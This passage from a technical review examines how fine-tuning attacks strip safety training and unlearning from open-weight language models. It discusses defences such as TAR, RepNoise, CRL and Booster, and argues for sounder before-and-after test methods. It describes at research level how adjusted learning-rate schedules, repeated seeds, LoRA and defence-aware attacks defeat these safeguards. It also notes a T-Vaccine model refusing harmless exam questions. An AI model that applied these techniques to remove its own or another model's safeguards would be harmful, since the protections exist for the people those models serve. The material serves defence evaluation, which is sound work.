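| Qwen3-8B, base | 10% | 4.80 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 11% | 4.73 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 10% | 4.78 | 4.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 10% | 4.82 | 4.75 |

A model's overall score is close to the share of requests it answered multiplied by the average quality of its answers. By this estimate, refusals account for about three fifths of the gap between the two versions of Qwen3-4B, and weaker answers account for the rest. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions refuse almost equally often.

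The two Llama models refused equally often, so the post-trained one scored higher only because its answers were a little better. The pattern was stronger at 1 billion parameters, where the post-trained version refused 12% of requests, compared with 20% for the base version, and gave more specific answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model better at following instructions and that the model keeps this skill after the attack. If so, the training that makes a model safer at release can also make it more useful to an attacker who fine-tunes it.

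The ratings also show why small models look resistant. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 after the harmful attacks, the same as post-trained Qwen3-4B and well below the 0.84 of Qwen3-8B-Base. But it refused 12% of requests, hardly more than the 10% that Qwen3-8B-Base refused. Refusing only 10% would have raised its score by less than 0.02. The other 0.06 of the gap comes from vaguer and less convincing answers, so the small model is less capable rather than more resistant.

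Low capability limits the harm a model can do, so the lower score isn't wrong. But it would be a mistake to credit that score to the model's safeguards and expect a larger model with the same safeguards to score as low. Differences in capability could also distort the results of a study that pooled models of different sizes. If the small models gave poor answers both before and after the attack, their scores would be low both times, which would create a correlation that came from size.

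A few tests on larger models gave no sign that size protects them. With a LoRA attack and 30 tries instead of 40, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 Instruct 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. After jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, about the same as Qwen3-8B at 0.89.

### What the defended models kept

Of the five defences that Hossain and colleagues tested using the developers' own weights, only TAR and CRL clearly helped. CRL (contrastive representation learning) groups a model's internal representations of harmful prompts close together so that the model can't respond to them in detail. It is meant to resist attacks made through the prompt or the prompt's internal representation, not fine-tuning.

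| | Undefended Llama 3 Instruct 8B | CRL | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score after harmless fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.26 | – |
| Average score after harmful attacks | 0.85 | 0.85 | – |
| Worst-case score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro before any attack | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | about 0.18 |

CRL helped against accidental damage but had no effect on the average score after deliberate attacks. Samuel Simko, the first author of the CRL paper, is also an author of the benchmark, which makes the unfavourable result more believable. An earlier version of the TamperBench paper called CRL, under the name Triplet, a leading defence. Its jailbreak-tuning datasets were only 2% harmful, whereas those in the KDD version are entirely harmful. The stronger attacks may well explain why CRL did worse, although the benchmark also changed in other ways.

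TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, partly because some refusals survived the attacks. Across the harmful attacks, the TAR model refused an average of 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But it had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. In 22% of its answers, it did not give the letter of an option, which the prompt required. When a language model graded the answers by content instead, the score rose only to 24%, so formatting errors do not explain most of the loss.

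The low starting score also makes TAR's result harder to interpret. A score of 18% is about 25 right answers out of 140, and an attack that reduced that number by three would have exceeded the 10% limit. Chance could therefore have excluded some strong attacks on TAR and made its worst case look better than it was.

How much a defence seems to help also depends on the judge. Hossain and colleagues graded the same kind of replies again with a smaller model trained to predict StrongREJECT scores. By this measure, the undefended model averaged 0.76 after the harmful attacks, CRL 0.70 and TAR 0.41, so CRL appears to have a small benefit that was absent from the first judge's scores. Results on other safety tests only partly match these. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, the change in the StrongREJECT score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the change on JailbreakBench and 0.54 with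 the change on a test based on companies' usage policies.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three starting models: base Llama 3 8B, its post-trained version and Qwen3-8B. This comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the defended models share a starting point with an undefended control. Before the main test, they checked whether each defence worked under easier conditions, mostly on other models:

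| Defence | Method | Result of the easier check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Penalises how much a simulated harmful step would teach the model | Score after LoRA attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
| CRL | Groups the representations of harmful prompts | Success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data, mostly general instructions and answers, to make the text more predictable | Score after LoRA attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 |
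| T-Vaccine | Applies Vaccine to selected layers | 7% harmful replies after training on data that was 10% harmful |
| TAR | Trains against longer simulated attacks | Average score after five attacks fell from 0.760 to 0.717 |
| SDD | Trains the model to answer harmful requests with irrelevant text | Worked against an attack with ten examples |
| RSN-Tune | Trains only neurons linked to safety | No benefit, even with its developers' own code |

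Six of the seven defences showed some benefit in these checks. Under the full set of harmful attacks, the average scores of Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD were within 0.04 of the undefended control's on both post-trained Llama and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on post-trained Llama but did not lower it on the other two models.

CTRL and T-Vaccine damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. The damaged models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT after the harmful attacks. CTRL's damage seems to come from the training data or settings, since ordinary training on the same data did as much damage. T-Vaccine's model often refused harmless exam questions when the prompt contained no worked examples. Such a model would probably also refuse most harmful requests and look very safe at release, so a good score before an attack may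 only mean that the model refuses nearly everything.

### The same defence under a weak attack and a strong one

Several of these defences failed against attacks much stronger than their developers had planned for. To test them more fairly, Hossain and colleagues designed a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. They searched for the attack's best settings against the undefended model, then tuned the defence to resist it. To let the attacker adapt, they searched again for the best settings of both the weak and the strong attack, this time against the tuned defence.

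They did this for Booster and for a simplified TAR that simulates only one attack step. With tuned settings, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the weakened attack to 0.07, but base Llama 3 8B's only to 0.41, starting from 0.56 in both cases. The simplified TAR lowered the score of post-trained Llama from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning usually also reduced the loss of utility. For example, the drop in MMLU-Pro that Booster caused on post-trained Llama shrank from 0.14 to 0.08.

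Under the strong LoRA attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82, whether tuned or not. The tuned Booster version of Qwen3-8B went from one of the safest results in the benchmark to failing like the others when only the attack changed. A developer who had tested it before and after only the weak attack would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about its safety against determined attackers.

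This fits the theory of slopes, in which a defence can slow an attack without stopping it. Booster's penalty covers only one simulated step. The strong and weak attacks differed in both the length of training and the share of harmful data, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. A provider that screens uploads and limits training might face something like the weak attack, and would find the tuned defence's score of 0.07 valuable, but those limits don't apply to someone who downloads the model.

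### Whether results under one attack predict results under another

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model's resistance to one kind of attack predicts its resistance to another in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using models that had unlearned dangerous biology. Testers can't try every prompt that a future attacker might invent, so the researchers mainly wanted to know whether tampering with a model's weights or activations reveals weaknesses that new prompts could exploit.

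Researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 Instruct 8B and saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. Adding a TAR model released by its developers brought the total to 65. They tested each one with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks disturbed the activations, one removed the least important weights, and one fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia text. The other two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one with LoRA and one by updating all the weights. For every attack, the researchers recorded how much the model's score on the WMDP biology questions rose.

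Results from the prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97). Results from the tampering attacks correlated less strongly, both with one another and with those from the prompt attacks. The tampering attacks that best predicted which models were vulnerable to prompt attacks were disturbing the activations, removing weights and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text. But three underlying dimensions accounted for 89% of the variation across all eleven attacks, so the attacks probably exploit some of the same weaknesses.

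Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful for setting an upper limit on the effect of prompt attacks than for predicting it. The better of the two versions raised the score at least as much as the best prompt attack did in 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known only to team members with ties to the institute. The correlations were weaker, but fine-tuning still raised the score at least as much in 60 of the 65 models. A tester who wants a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks might achieve can therefore fine-tune the model and expect the score to rise at least as much in most cases.

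The correlations may partly reflect how Che and colleagues calculated the rises in score. For each model, they subtracted the same starting score from the result of every attack. A version saved early in unlearning still answers most questions correctly, so no attack can raise its score much, whereas a later version has more room to rise under all of them. This alone would make the results of different attacks correlate. They gave more weight to models that had unlearned well, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. They also point out that the 65 models are not independent.

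Similar tests on refusal were less conclusive. Nine publicly available versions of Llama 3 Instruct 8B, most of them trained to refuse, showed no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the five prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. The success of tampering did correlate with that of a stronger private attack, which spreads its prompts over several turns of conversation.

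Che and colleagues also give scores before and after the attacks for the best version from each unlearning method, next to the original model. Both gains can be calculated from these, which makes this one of the few direct tests of whether the first predicts the second. Lower scores are safer, and guessing earns about 0.25:

| Version | Before | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Baseline gain | Post-attack gain |
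|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (control) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | – |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
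| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

ELM, which trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, had the largest baseline gain and no post-attack gain. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between the two gains is −0.59, so methods that looked safer before tampering tended to be less safe after it. TAR and GradDiff had largely lost the ability to write fluently, but leaving them out changes the correlation only to −0.53.

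These results don't show that a good score before an attack makes a model worse afterwards, since chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in eight. The researchers also picked each method's best version partly for its low score before the attack, so all eight scored close to guessing, with only small differences between them. ELM's 0.24 and RMU's 0.26 both suggest a model with no usable knowledge of the subject. The table is reasonable evidence against a strong positive relationship among unlearning methods that all look successful, but we can learn little from it about whether a method that clearly fails before an attack would also do badly after it.

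The first score was probably so uninformative because most of these methods, like the unlearning that O'Brien and colleagues tested, had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The knowledge returned after very little training. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, although the settings they list include some with 50.

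## Retests with other seeds, settings and longer training

In the comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR kept most of its baseline gain after tampering, while the other seven methods lost most or all of theirs. But post-attack scores come from particular runs of particular attacks, and the same attack may do more damage when rerun. If these scores vary a lot between runs, no measurement at release can predict them well.

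### How much a score moves by chance

Two runs of an attack can give different results even with the same data and settings, because training programs usually shuffle the examples and the order affects the final weights. A number called the random seed determines random choices like this, so researchers can repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the result varies. Test results can also vary if the model samples its words. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable word, and at zero it always picks the most probable one.

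In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two collections of harmless instructions. To measure variation across both seeds and training length, they repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

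Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model's scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. Two single runs would then differ by more than 0.10 about one time in fifteen, even with no real difference between the models. This was the most extreme case in the study, so the usual spread is smaller.

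When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times without retraining it, the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model, given the same hostile request twice, scolded the user the first time and wrote the abuse the second time. The second score in a before-and-after comparison therefore tends to be noisier, and testing each model only once would not reveal this.

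Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no visible effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher using one seed might have concluded the opposite. The content of the data mattered more than the temperature, as the Llama model's harmfulness rose far less when it trained on its own answers than when it trained on answers people wrote to the same questions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the safety benchmark or the judge.

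### RepNoise and TAR on a second try

These experiments used harmless data and undefended models. In their paper on the durability of safeguards, Qi and colleagues looked for the same instability in defended models under attack. They chose RepNoise and TAR because the developers of both had stated clearly which attacks each defence was meant to stop.

The developers of RepNoise had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The developers of TAR had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and had tested it against 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues attacked the models that the developers had released, and changed one part of the test at a time:

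| Change to the test | RepNoise | TAR (biology questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs, with the examples in random order | Worst run almost as harmful as the undefended model at two of three learning rates | Worst run above 60% correct for all three attacks |
| A different training program | As vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks generally more stable and successful |
| A different learning-rate schedule | – | Score largely recovered every time |
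| No harmful examples in the data | Harmful answers largely returned after 100 examples | Score largely recovered |
| A different prompt format, no attack | – | First version rose from near 25% to above 45% |

For TAR, random guessing scores 25%, and the model without the defence scores about 71%. TAR's developers reported that two of the three attacks in the first row failed completely and that the other raised the score to about 45%. If the undefended model had stayed at 71%, TAR's post-attack gain would have been about 45 points in the reported run of either failed attack, but less than 11 points in the worst of five runs.

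The developers' scores fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found, and Qi and colleagues reproduced the original RepNoise results when they removed the randomness, so the retests don't show that the developers misreported anything. The original RepNoise code kept the examples in a fixed order and always picked the most probable word, so repeating it could not have shown any variation. TAR's developers had switched shuffling on, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step in the program could undo it.

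An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the most successful result. Suppose that an attack defeats a defence in one run out of five. A researcher who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold, but an attacker who runs it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success, and with twenty runs the chance is 99%. The average over many runs is useful for comparing defences, but it should not be used to claim that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

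Averaging over different attacks can hide failures in the same way. TAR's main result was a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on one biology dataset. Only two used LoRA, which TAR's developers had found to defeat much of the protection. If 26 attacks left a model at 30% and two took it to 65%, the mean would be 32.5%, and the model would look safe from the mean alone.

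Qi and colleagues switched to a standard training program, which many people have tested and improved over the years, and this made the attacks on both defences more reliable. The program written for RepNoise had faults, such as training the model to reproduce the blank filler that pads short examples to equal length. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions for RepNoise appeared in the data used to train and attack it. When they repeated the attack with separate data and 699 new questions, RepNoise was still no safer than the undefended model.

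### Why a small change in settings could undo TAR

Qi and colleagues looked at what happened inside the attacks that TAR resisted. In the first few training steps, the gradient was enormous and the attacker's loss shot up. They suspect that the resulting updates were so large that they broke the model. In the theory of slopes, a large gradient should help an attacker, but only if the steps are small enough. For one step with learning rate η,

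L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

where H is again the matrix of second derivatives. When the surface curves sharply upwards, the last term can outweigh the one before it, so the step overshoots and the loss rises. TAR seems to have relied on this instability. With a schedule that steadied the early steps, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, at almost the same computing cost as before.

This also shows why the number of attacks in a test can be misleading. A developer could run 20 attacks that all fail for the same reason and learn little more than from running one. A single attack designed to avoid that cause of failure would be more informative, but the developer would first have to understand how the defence works.

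The attacks without harmful examples show that neither defence had removed the knowledge it targeted. For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used two sets of 100 examples, neither containing a harmful request. For TAR, they used the biology text that its developers had set aside as harmless. That text could have taught the model some useful background, so the TAR result is a little weaker as evidence than if the model had recovered the knowledge after training on an unrelated subject.

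### When the score before the attack is wrong

The last row of the table covers safety at release. TAR's first version scored close to guessing in the standard test, which gives the model a question without the formatting that a chat program adds. When Qi and colleagues added that formatting and had GPT-4o or people read the full answers, the score rose above 45% without any change to the weights.

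They also tried four prompt formats with the simpler grading method, which takes the most probable of the four answer letters. In this table, the "start marker" is a symbol that tells the model a new text is beginning. The baseline gains are in percentage points:

| Prompt format | Undefended | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 | Baseline gain, version 1 | Baseline gain, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
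| Standard | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% | 47.1 | 43.0 |
| Start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% | 33.4 | 48.9 |
| Chat formatting | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% | 26.5 | 31.4 |
| Both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% | 14.8 | 25.1 |

Version 1's baseline gain ranges from 14.8 to 47.1 points, depending on small details of the prompt. Some of this variation comes from the undefended model, which often replies to chat-formatted questions in full sentences, so grading by letter underestimates its accuracy. But the start marker alone raised the defended model's score by almost 16 points and the undefended model's by only 2. Version 1 looks safer than version 2 with the standard prompt but less safe with the other three.

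A study that found little connection between scores before and after an attack might therefore have used a poor test before the attack. A better test of version 1 at release would have shown that it still had some of the knowledge.

Version 2 often gives nonsense answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a test of school maths, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and 21.1% on a programming test, compared with 54.7%. On the general harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, the undefended model complied with 22.2%, version 1 with 58.3% and version 2 with 32.2%. So TAR has a large baseline gain if "safe" means lacking dangerous biology knowledge, but a negative one if it means refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the model forget some of its earlier safety training.

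### What the developers and their critics agree on

Qi and colleagues checked with the developers of both defences, RepNoise and TAR, that they had reproduced the methods correctly, and several of the developers commented on the paper. Qi and colleagues credit the defences as early progress on a hard problem, and say that they may still make an attack take more effort in some cases and that later versions may be stronger. They mainly object to claims that go beyond what the tests showed.

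TAR's developers released version 2 after Qi and colleagues had finished testing version 1, but independently of that work. They said the data meant to preserve version 1's ordinary abilities had contained a lot of biology, which they had since removed. Version 2 no longer gave better answers with chat formatting. At the developers' request, Qi and colleagues used version 2 for their main results, including the five-run attacks that took TAR above 60%.

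### Larger steps and longer training

An attacker can also use a higher learning rate or more passes through the data. A provider's customer might do the same for innocent reasons, because some tasks need it. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, tested four earlier defences under this kind of training, alongside their own method, which removes harmful weights after fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on school maths problems, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies at five learning rates, each ten times the one before. LDIFS is a defence applied during fine-tuning that keeps the model's internal representations close to those of the safety-trained model.

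| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended control | 52.8 | 70.3 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| RepNoise | 52.5 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 75.5 |
| Vaccine | 46.5 | 66.0 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 77.5 |
| Lisa | 52.3 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| LDIFS | 53.2 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Antidote | 53.5 | 61.8 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

Lisa and LDIFS beat the control by 15.7 and 21.1 points at the middle learning rate, but by only 2.5 and 1.3 at the highest. Huang and colleagues explain that such defences try to keep the model near its safe starting point, and large training steps move it away. RepNoise hardly helped at any of the learning rates, so there is little reason to blame the higher ones for its failure.

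The study has no scores from before fine-tuning. The lowest rate comes closest, since models trained at that rate learned very little maths. At that rate, Vaccine was 6.3 points safer than the control, but the lead was gone at the middle rate. A test with film reviews shows a similar change. After training on harmless reviews alone, RepNoise gave harmful replies 42.4% of the time and the control 52.3%. With 5% harmful data, the figures were 79.2% and 76.7%. The last gap is small, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs, but RepNoise's lead of almost ten points had clearly disappeared.

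The maths scores suggest that Lisa and LDIFS were safe partly because their models learned little. At the middle learning rate, the LDIFS model solved 5.4% of the maths problems, compared with 23.1% for the control. When Lisa's training went from five passes through the data to ten, its model's rate of harmful replies jumped from 54.8% to 71.5%, and the share of maths problems it solved jumped from 4.5% to 21.7%. The model learned the customer's task and the harmful behaviour at about the same time, so a customer who needed the maths would have had to accept the loss of safety.

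Antidote was the least sensitive to the settings, as its developers had intended. Its harmfulness score rose from 61.5% after one pass to 63.6% after forty, while Lisa's rose from 55.4% to 75.0%. But the model was still unsafe, since it gave harmful replies more than 60% of the time, and Ham and colleagues later found that Antidote's results varied widely between runs.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, extended the training to 50 passes. They found that the prevailing defences passed a harmfulness score of 30% within ten passes, and some failed by the fifth. In their main comparison, they trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for 20 passes on data that was 10% harmful. Averaged over four harmless tasks, the percentages of harmful replies were as follows:

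| Defence | Harmful replies after 20 passes |
|---|---|
| Undefended control | 70.7% |
| Vaccine | 62.5% |
| Booster | 62.3% |
| Lisa | 52.5% |
| DeepAlign | 25.1% |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | 5.7% |

DeepAlign limits how far fine-tuning can change the model's choice of output tokens. Lu and colleagues propose Safety Bottleneck Regularization. Booster did far better in its own paper's test on Gemma 2. The two tests used different models, data and training settings, so the number of passes may not be the only reason. Lu and colleagues used the recommended settings for Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, and tuning these defences for long training might have improved their results.

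### Why the defences give way

Lu and colleagues attribute the failures of defences to the number of weights in a model. A defence can restrict a few of the model's properties, but a model with billions of weights can still become harmful in many ways that satisfy those restrictions. They tested this by training models on harmful examples while holding one property nearly fixed.

The first test limited the distance between the current weights and the original ones, which Lisa is also designed to keep small. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmfulness score rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88. The weights kept changing without moving further from the originals. The second test limited the shift in internal representations that Vaccine is designed to withstand. The shift stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, but the harmfulness score rose from 12% to 59%.

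They also confined the training to small, randomly chosen parts of the space of possible weight changes. Every attempt succeeded, though most should have failed if only a few directions led to harmful behaviour. This is a serious problem for a defence that tries to identify and block harmful directions. Some directions may still be harder for an attacker than others, and a defence could still be useful if it made attacks along the unblocked directions much slower.

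Their own method restricts the model's final internal state, from which it computes the next token. Before the customer's training, the provider records this state at the end of several harmful requests. The training then minimises

ordinary loss + λ × average of ‖current state − recorded state‖²

with λ setting the strength of the second term. Eight requests were enough for the result in the table, and the method still kept the score below 10% with just one. The recorded state comes from the end of the request, so it mainly determines how the reply begins. Refusals that depend on a few opening tokens can be fragile, and it would be worth testing whether this protection survives when an attacker writes the start of the reply. Like other fine-tuning-stage defences, the method cannot protect an open-weight model.

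Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, reach a similar conclusion about defences that developers apply before release. They reviewed 15 of these and found two basic strategies. Most, including Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster and TAR, try to keep harmful training from making progress. Others, including SDD, let the attacker make the model harmful but try to ruin its ordinary abilities in the process. Both strategies change how the model responds to training near the released weights, without removing the harmful behaviour itself.

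Zloczower and colleagues then attacked the defences using knowledge of how they worked, with the aim of producing a model that was both harmful and useful. They report that this broke every defence they tested. Their test is harder than the one by Qi and colleagues, who mostly varied ordinary settings, so a defence that passed the earlier test could still fail this one. The difference matters most for defences that ruin the model. These look strong against an attacker who cares only about harmful replies, but a real attacker would want the model to keep working and could plan for that.

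If this diagnosis is right, longer training should weaken many defences that look good after a short attack, because the attacker has more time to move the model out of the region that the developer prepared.

### Scoring the whole attack

A score taken only at the end of an attack doesn't show how long the defence held. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Their benchmark tests each model every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. At each point t, it multiplies two scores:

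resistance(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Capability is its average accuracy on three tests of general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The product is low if either score is low, so a model can't do well by answering everything with gibberish. The final score, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of this product. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack:

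integral = (1/T) × ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

Suppose a model's capability stays at 0.6 while its safety drops suddenly from 0.7 to 0.3. Over 500 steps, the average of capability times safety is 0.372 if the drop comes at step 400, and 0.204 if it comes at step 50. A single test at step 500 would give both models the same score. However, the advantage of the later drop depends on when the researcher stops. Over 5,000 steps, the model whose safety dropped at step 400 would average only 0.199. An attacker who can run the extra steps gets the same harmful model in both cases.

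These are the results for Llama 3 with three defences, and for the undefended model that Dahlgren and Muhamed compare them with:

| Model (8 billion parameters) | Integral |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 with latent adversarial training (LAT) | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 with representation rerouting (RR), the technique behind circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 with TAR | 0.145 |

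The text of the paper gives TAR 0.161 instead of 0.145, but it comes last among the eleven models with either number.

Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that LAT outperforms the undefended baseline, but the difference is only 0.005, and each test had only 100 questions. If a model's capability is about 0.6, one more wrong answer on the biology test at every point would raise its score by 0.006, which is more than LAT's lead. The baseline is also the wrong model, because it is Llama 3.1 and the defences started from the earlier Llama 3. Without results for undefended Llama 3, nobody can tell whether LAT made it more resistant or RR made it less so.

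A bigger problem is that the integral mixes a model's starting level with its resistance. A model whose safety stayed at 0.75 and capability at 0.40 throughout the attack would have resisted perfectly, but would score only 0.30. Another model might keep a capability of 0.70 while its safety fell steadily from 0.75 to 0.30. It would end up no safer than a model that knows the subject well, yet it would score 0.37 because it was more capable to begin with.

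Starting levels may explain much of the published ranking. Eight of the eleven models had no added defence, including the two at the top, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini with 0.358 and Qwen3 1.7B with 0.334. Nobody had removed dangerous biology knowledge from these models, so a high safety score could simply mean that they had little of it to begin with. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's synthetic training data may have made it robust, which is possible, but the integral alone can't distinguish robustness from a lack of dangerous knowledge at the start. They also found that the integral stayed stable when they varied the attack, and took this as a sign that it measures something intrinsic to each model, but a score that depended mostly on the starting level would be stable too.

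TAR's result shows a different weakness. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only 8.3% of the biology questions correctly, and its average capability was 0.144. Both accuracies are below the roughly 25% that a model without the knowledge would get by guessing on four-option questions. TAR was probably failing to give valid answers, which fits the nonsense that Qi and colleagues saw. Multiplying by capability correctly lowered its total, but its safety score was still far higher than ignorance could explain.

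Dividing the integral by the model's score at step zero would remove much of the effect of the starting level. In the example, the model that resisted perfectly would then get 1.0 and the other 0.7. But this would hide how safe and capable each model was at the start, so readers would need the starting scores as well. They would also need the full curves for safety and capability. The product can fall because a model has become more dangerous or less useful, and only the first helps an attacker.

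## How to run a credible before-and-after comparison

Developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but tests by other researchers supported only several hundred, according to a review by Stephen Casper and co-authors that Hossain and colleagues cite. Much of that gap probably comes from choices about the attack, the control and the scoring. A researcher can make these choices before training anything and publish them with the results.

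### The threat and the control

A threat statement describes the attacker a defence should stop. It covers the attacker's access to the model, their budget, whether they know how the defence works, and what counts as a successful attack. It should also include training settings, which are easy to leave out. The RepNoise paper assumed an attacker who changes the model only by fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues point out that its tests also covered only a limited range of learning rates, which the paper did not list among its assumptions. The paper acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defence, but someone who read only the assumptions would have expected it to hold at any learning rate.

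A narrow claim can still be worth making. Qi and colleagues count protection against accidental damage from harmless data as progress, provided the developer says plainly that they are claiming only this protection.

The undefended control should differ from the defended model only in the defence, and how to achieve that depends on the starting model. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists seven alignment-stage defences. Four of them (Vaccine, CTRL, Booster and T-Vaccine) started from a model without safety training, and the other three started from one that already refused harmful requests.

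If the starting model has no safety training, using it as the control would credit the defence with everything that ordinary safety training achieves. The control therefore needs ordinary training on the same safety examples as the defended model, for the same number of passes. This matters after the attack as well as before it, because Huang and colleagues found in a test on Llama 2 that ordinary safety training alone made the model slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

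If the starting model already refuses harmful requests, it can serve as the control. But most defences involve extra training, which can itself change a model. A second control, given ordinary training on the same extra data, separates that effect from the effect of the defence's method. Hossain and colleagues used such a control to show that CTRL's loss of utility wasn't specific to its method. Without worked examples in the prompt, their CTRL version of Llama 3 scored 0.08 on MMLU-Pro, and the control scored 0.03.

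### Scoring all the models in the same way

The researcher then measures U0, D0, U1 and D1 with the same requests, prompt format, sampling settings and judge. One prompt format isn't enough. When Qi and colleagues changed the format and the way they read the model's answers, the score of TAR's first version on the biology questions rose from about 25% to above 45%. They suggest trying several reasonable formats. The fair way is to use all of them on every model and report each result, instead of choosing a format for each model.

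A second judge is an easy way to check the first. When Hossain and colleagues regraded the benchmark with a small model that runs locally, post-trained Qwen3 models were still less harmful after the attacks than their base versions at all four model sizes, and post-trained Llama models were still more harmful than their base versions at all three. The gaps between post-trained and base models were less stable. For Qwen3-4B, the gap grew from 0.08 with the first judge to 0.13 with the second. A researcher could report the direction of such a result with some confidence, but should give both judges' figures for the gap.

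Evaluators should also read a sample of the replies, because refusals and incoherent replies both get a harmfulness score near zero, but only refusals show that safety training worked. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from post-trained Qwen3-4B before any attack and found that five were refusals and five were incoherent.

Utility should be measured with more than one test. With the second version of TAR, the model's MMLU score fell from 65.7% to 55.0%, which some developers might accept, but the model could hardly do school maths any more. Damage can also be concentrated in harmless subjects close to the dangerous one. Qi and colleagues asked the models 100 ordinary biology questions and measured the perplexity of the replies, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to another language model. It was 3.8 without a defence, 5.0 with TAR's first version and 16.4 with the second.

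Relying on one broad exam is easier to defend when checking whether an attack has ruined a model, which the researcher may have to do hundreds of times. Hossain and colleagues looked at 28 cases in which an attack had cut the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%. Scores on tests of conversation, maths, coding and following instructions had also fallen by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of these cases, depending on the test.

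### A separate attack for each model

The attack budget should be the same for every model, but the settings can differ. The settings that work best on the control may fail on a defended model even though a small adjustment would make them work, as happened with TAR. The search for settings should be equally thorough on the control. If a researcher tried 40 settings on the defended model and only one on the control, the measured post-attack gain would be too low.

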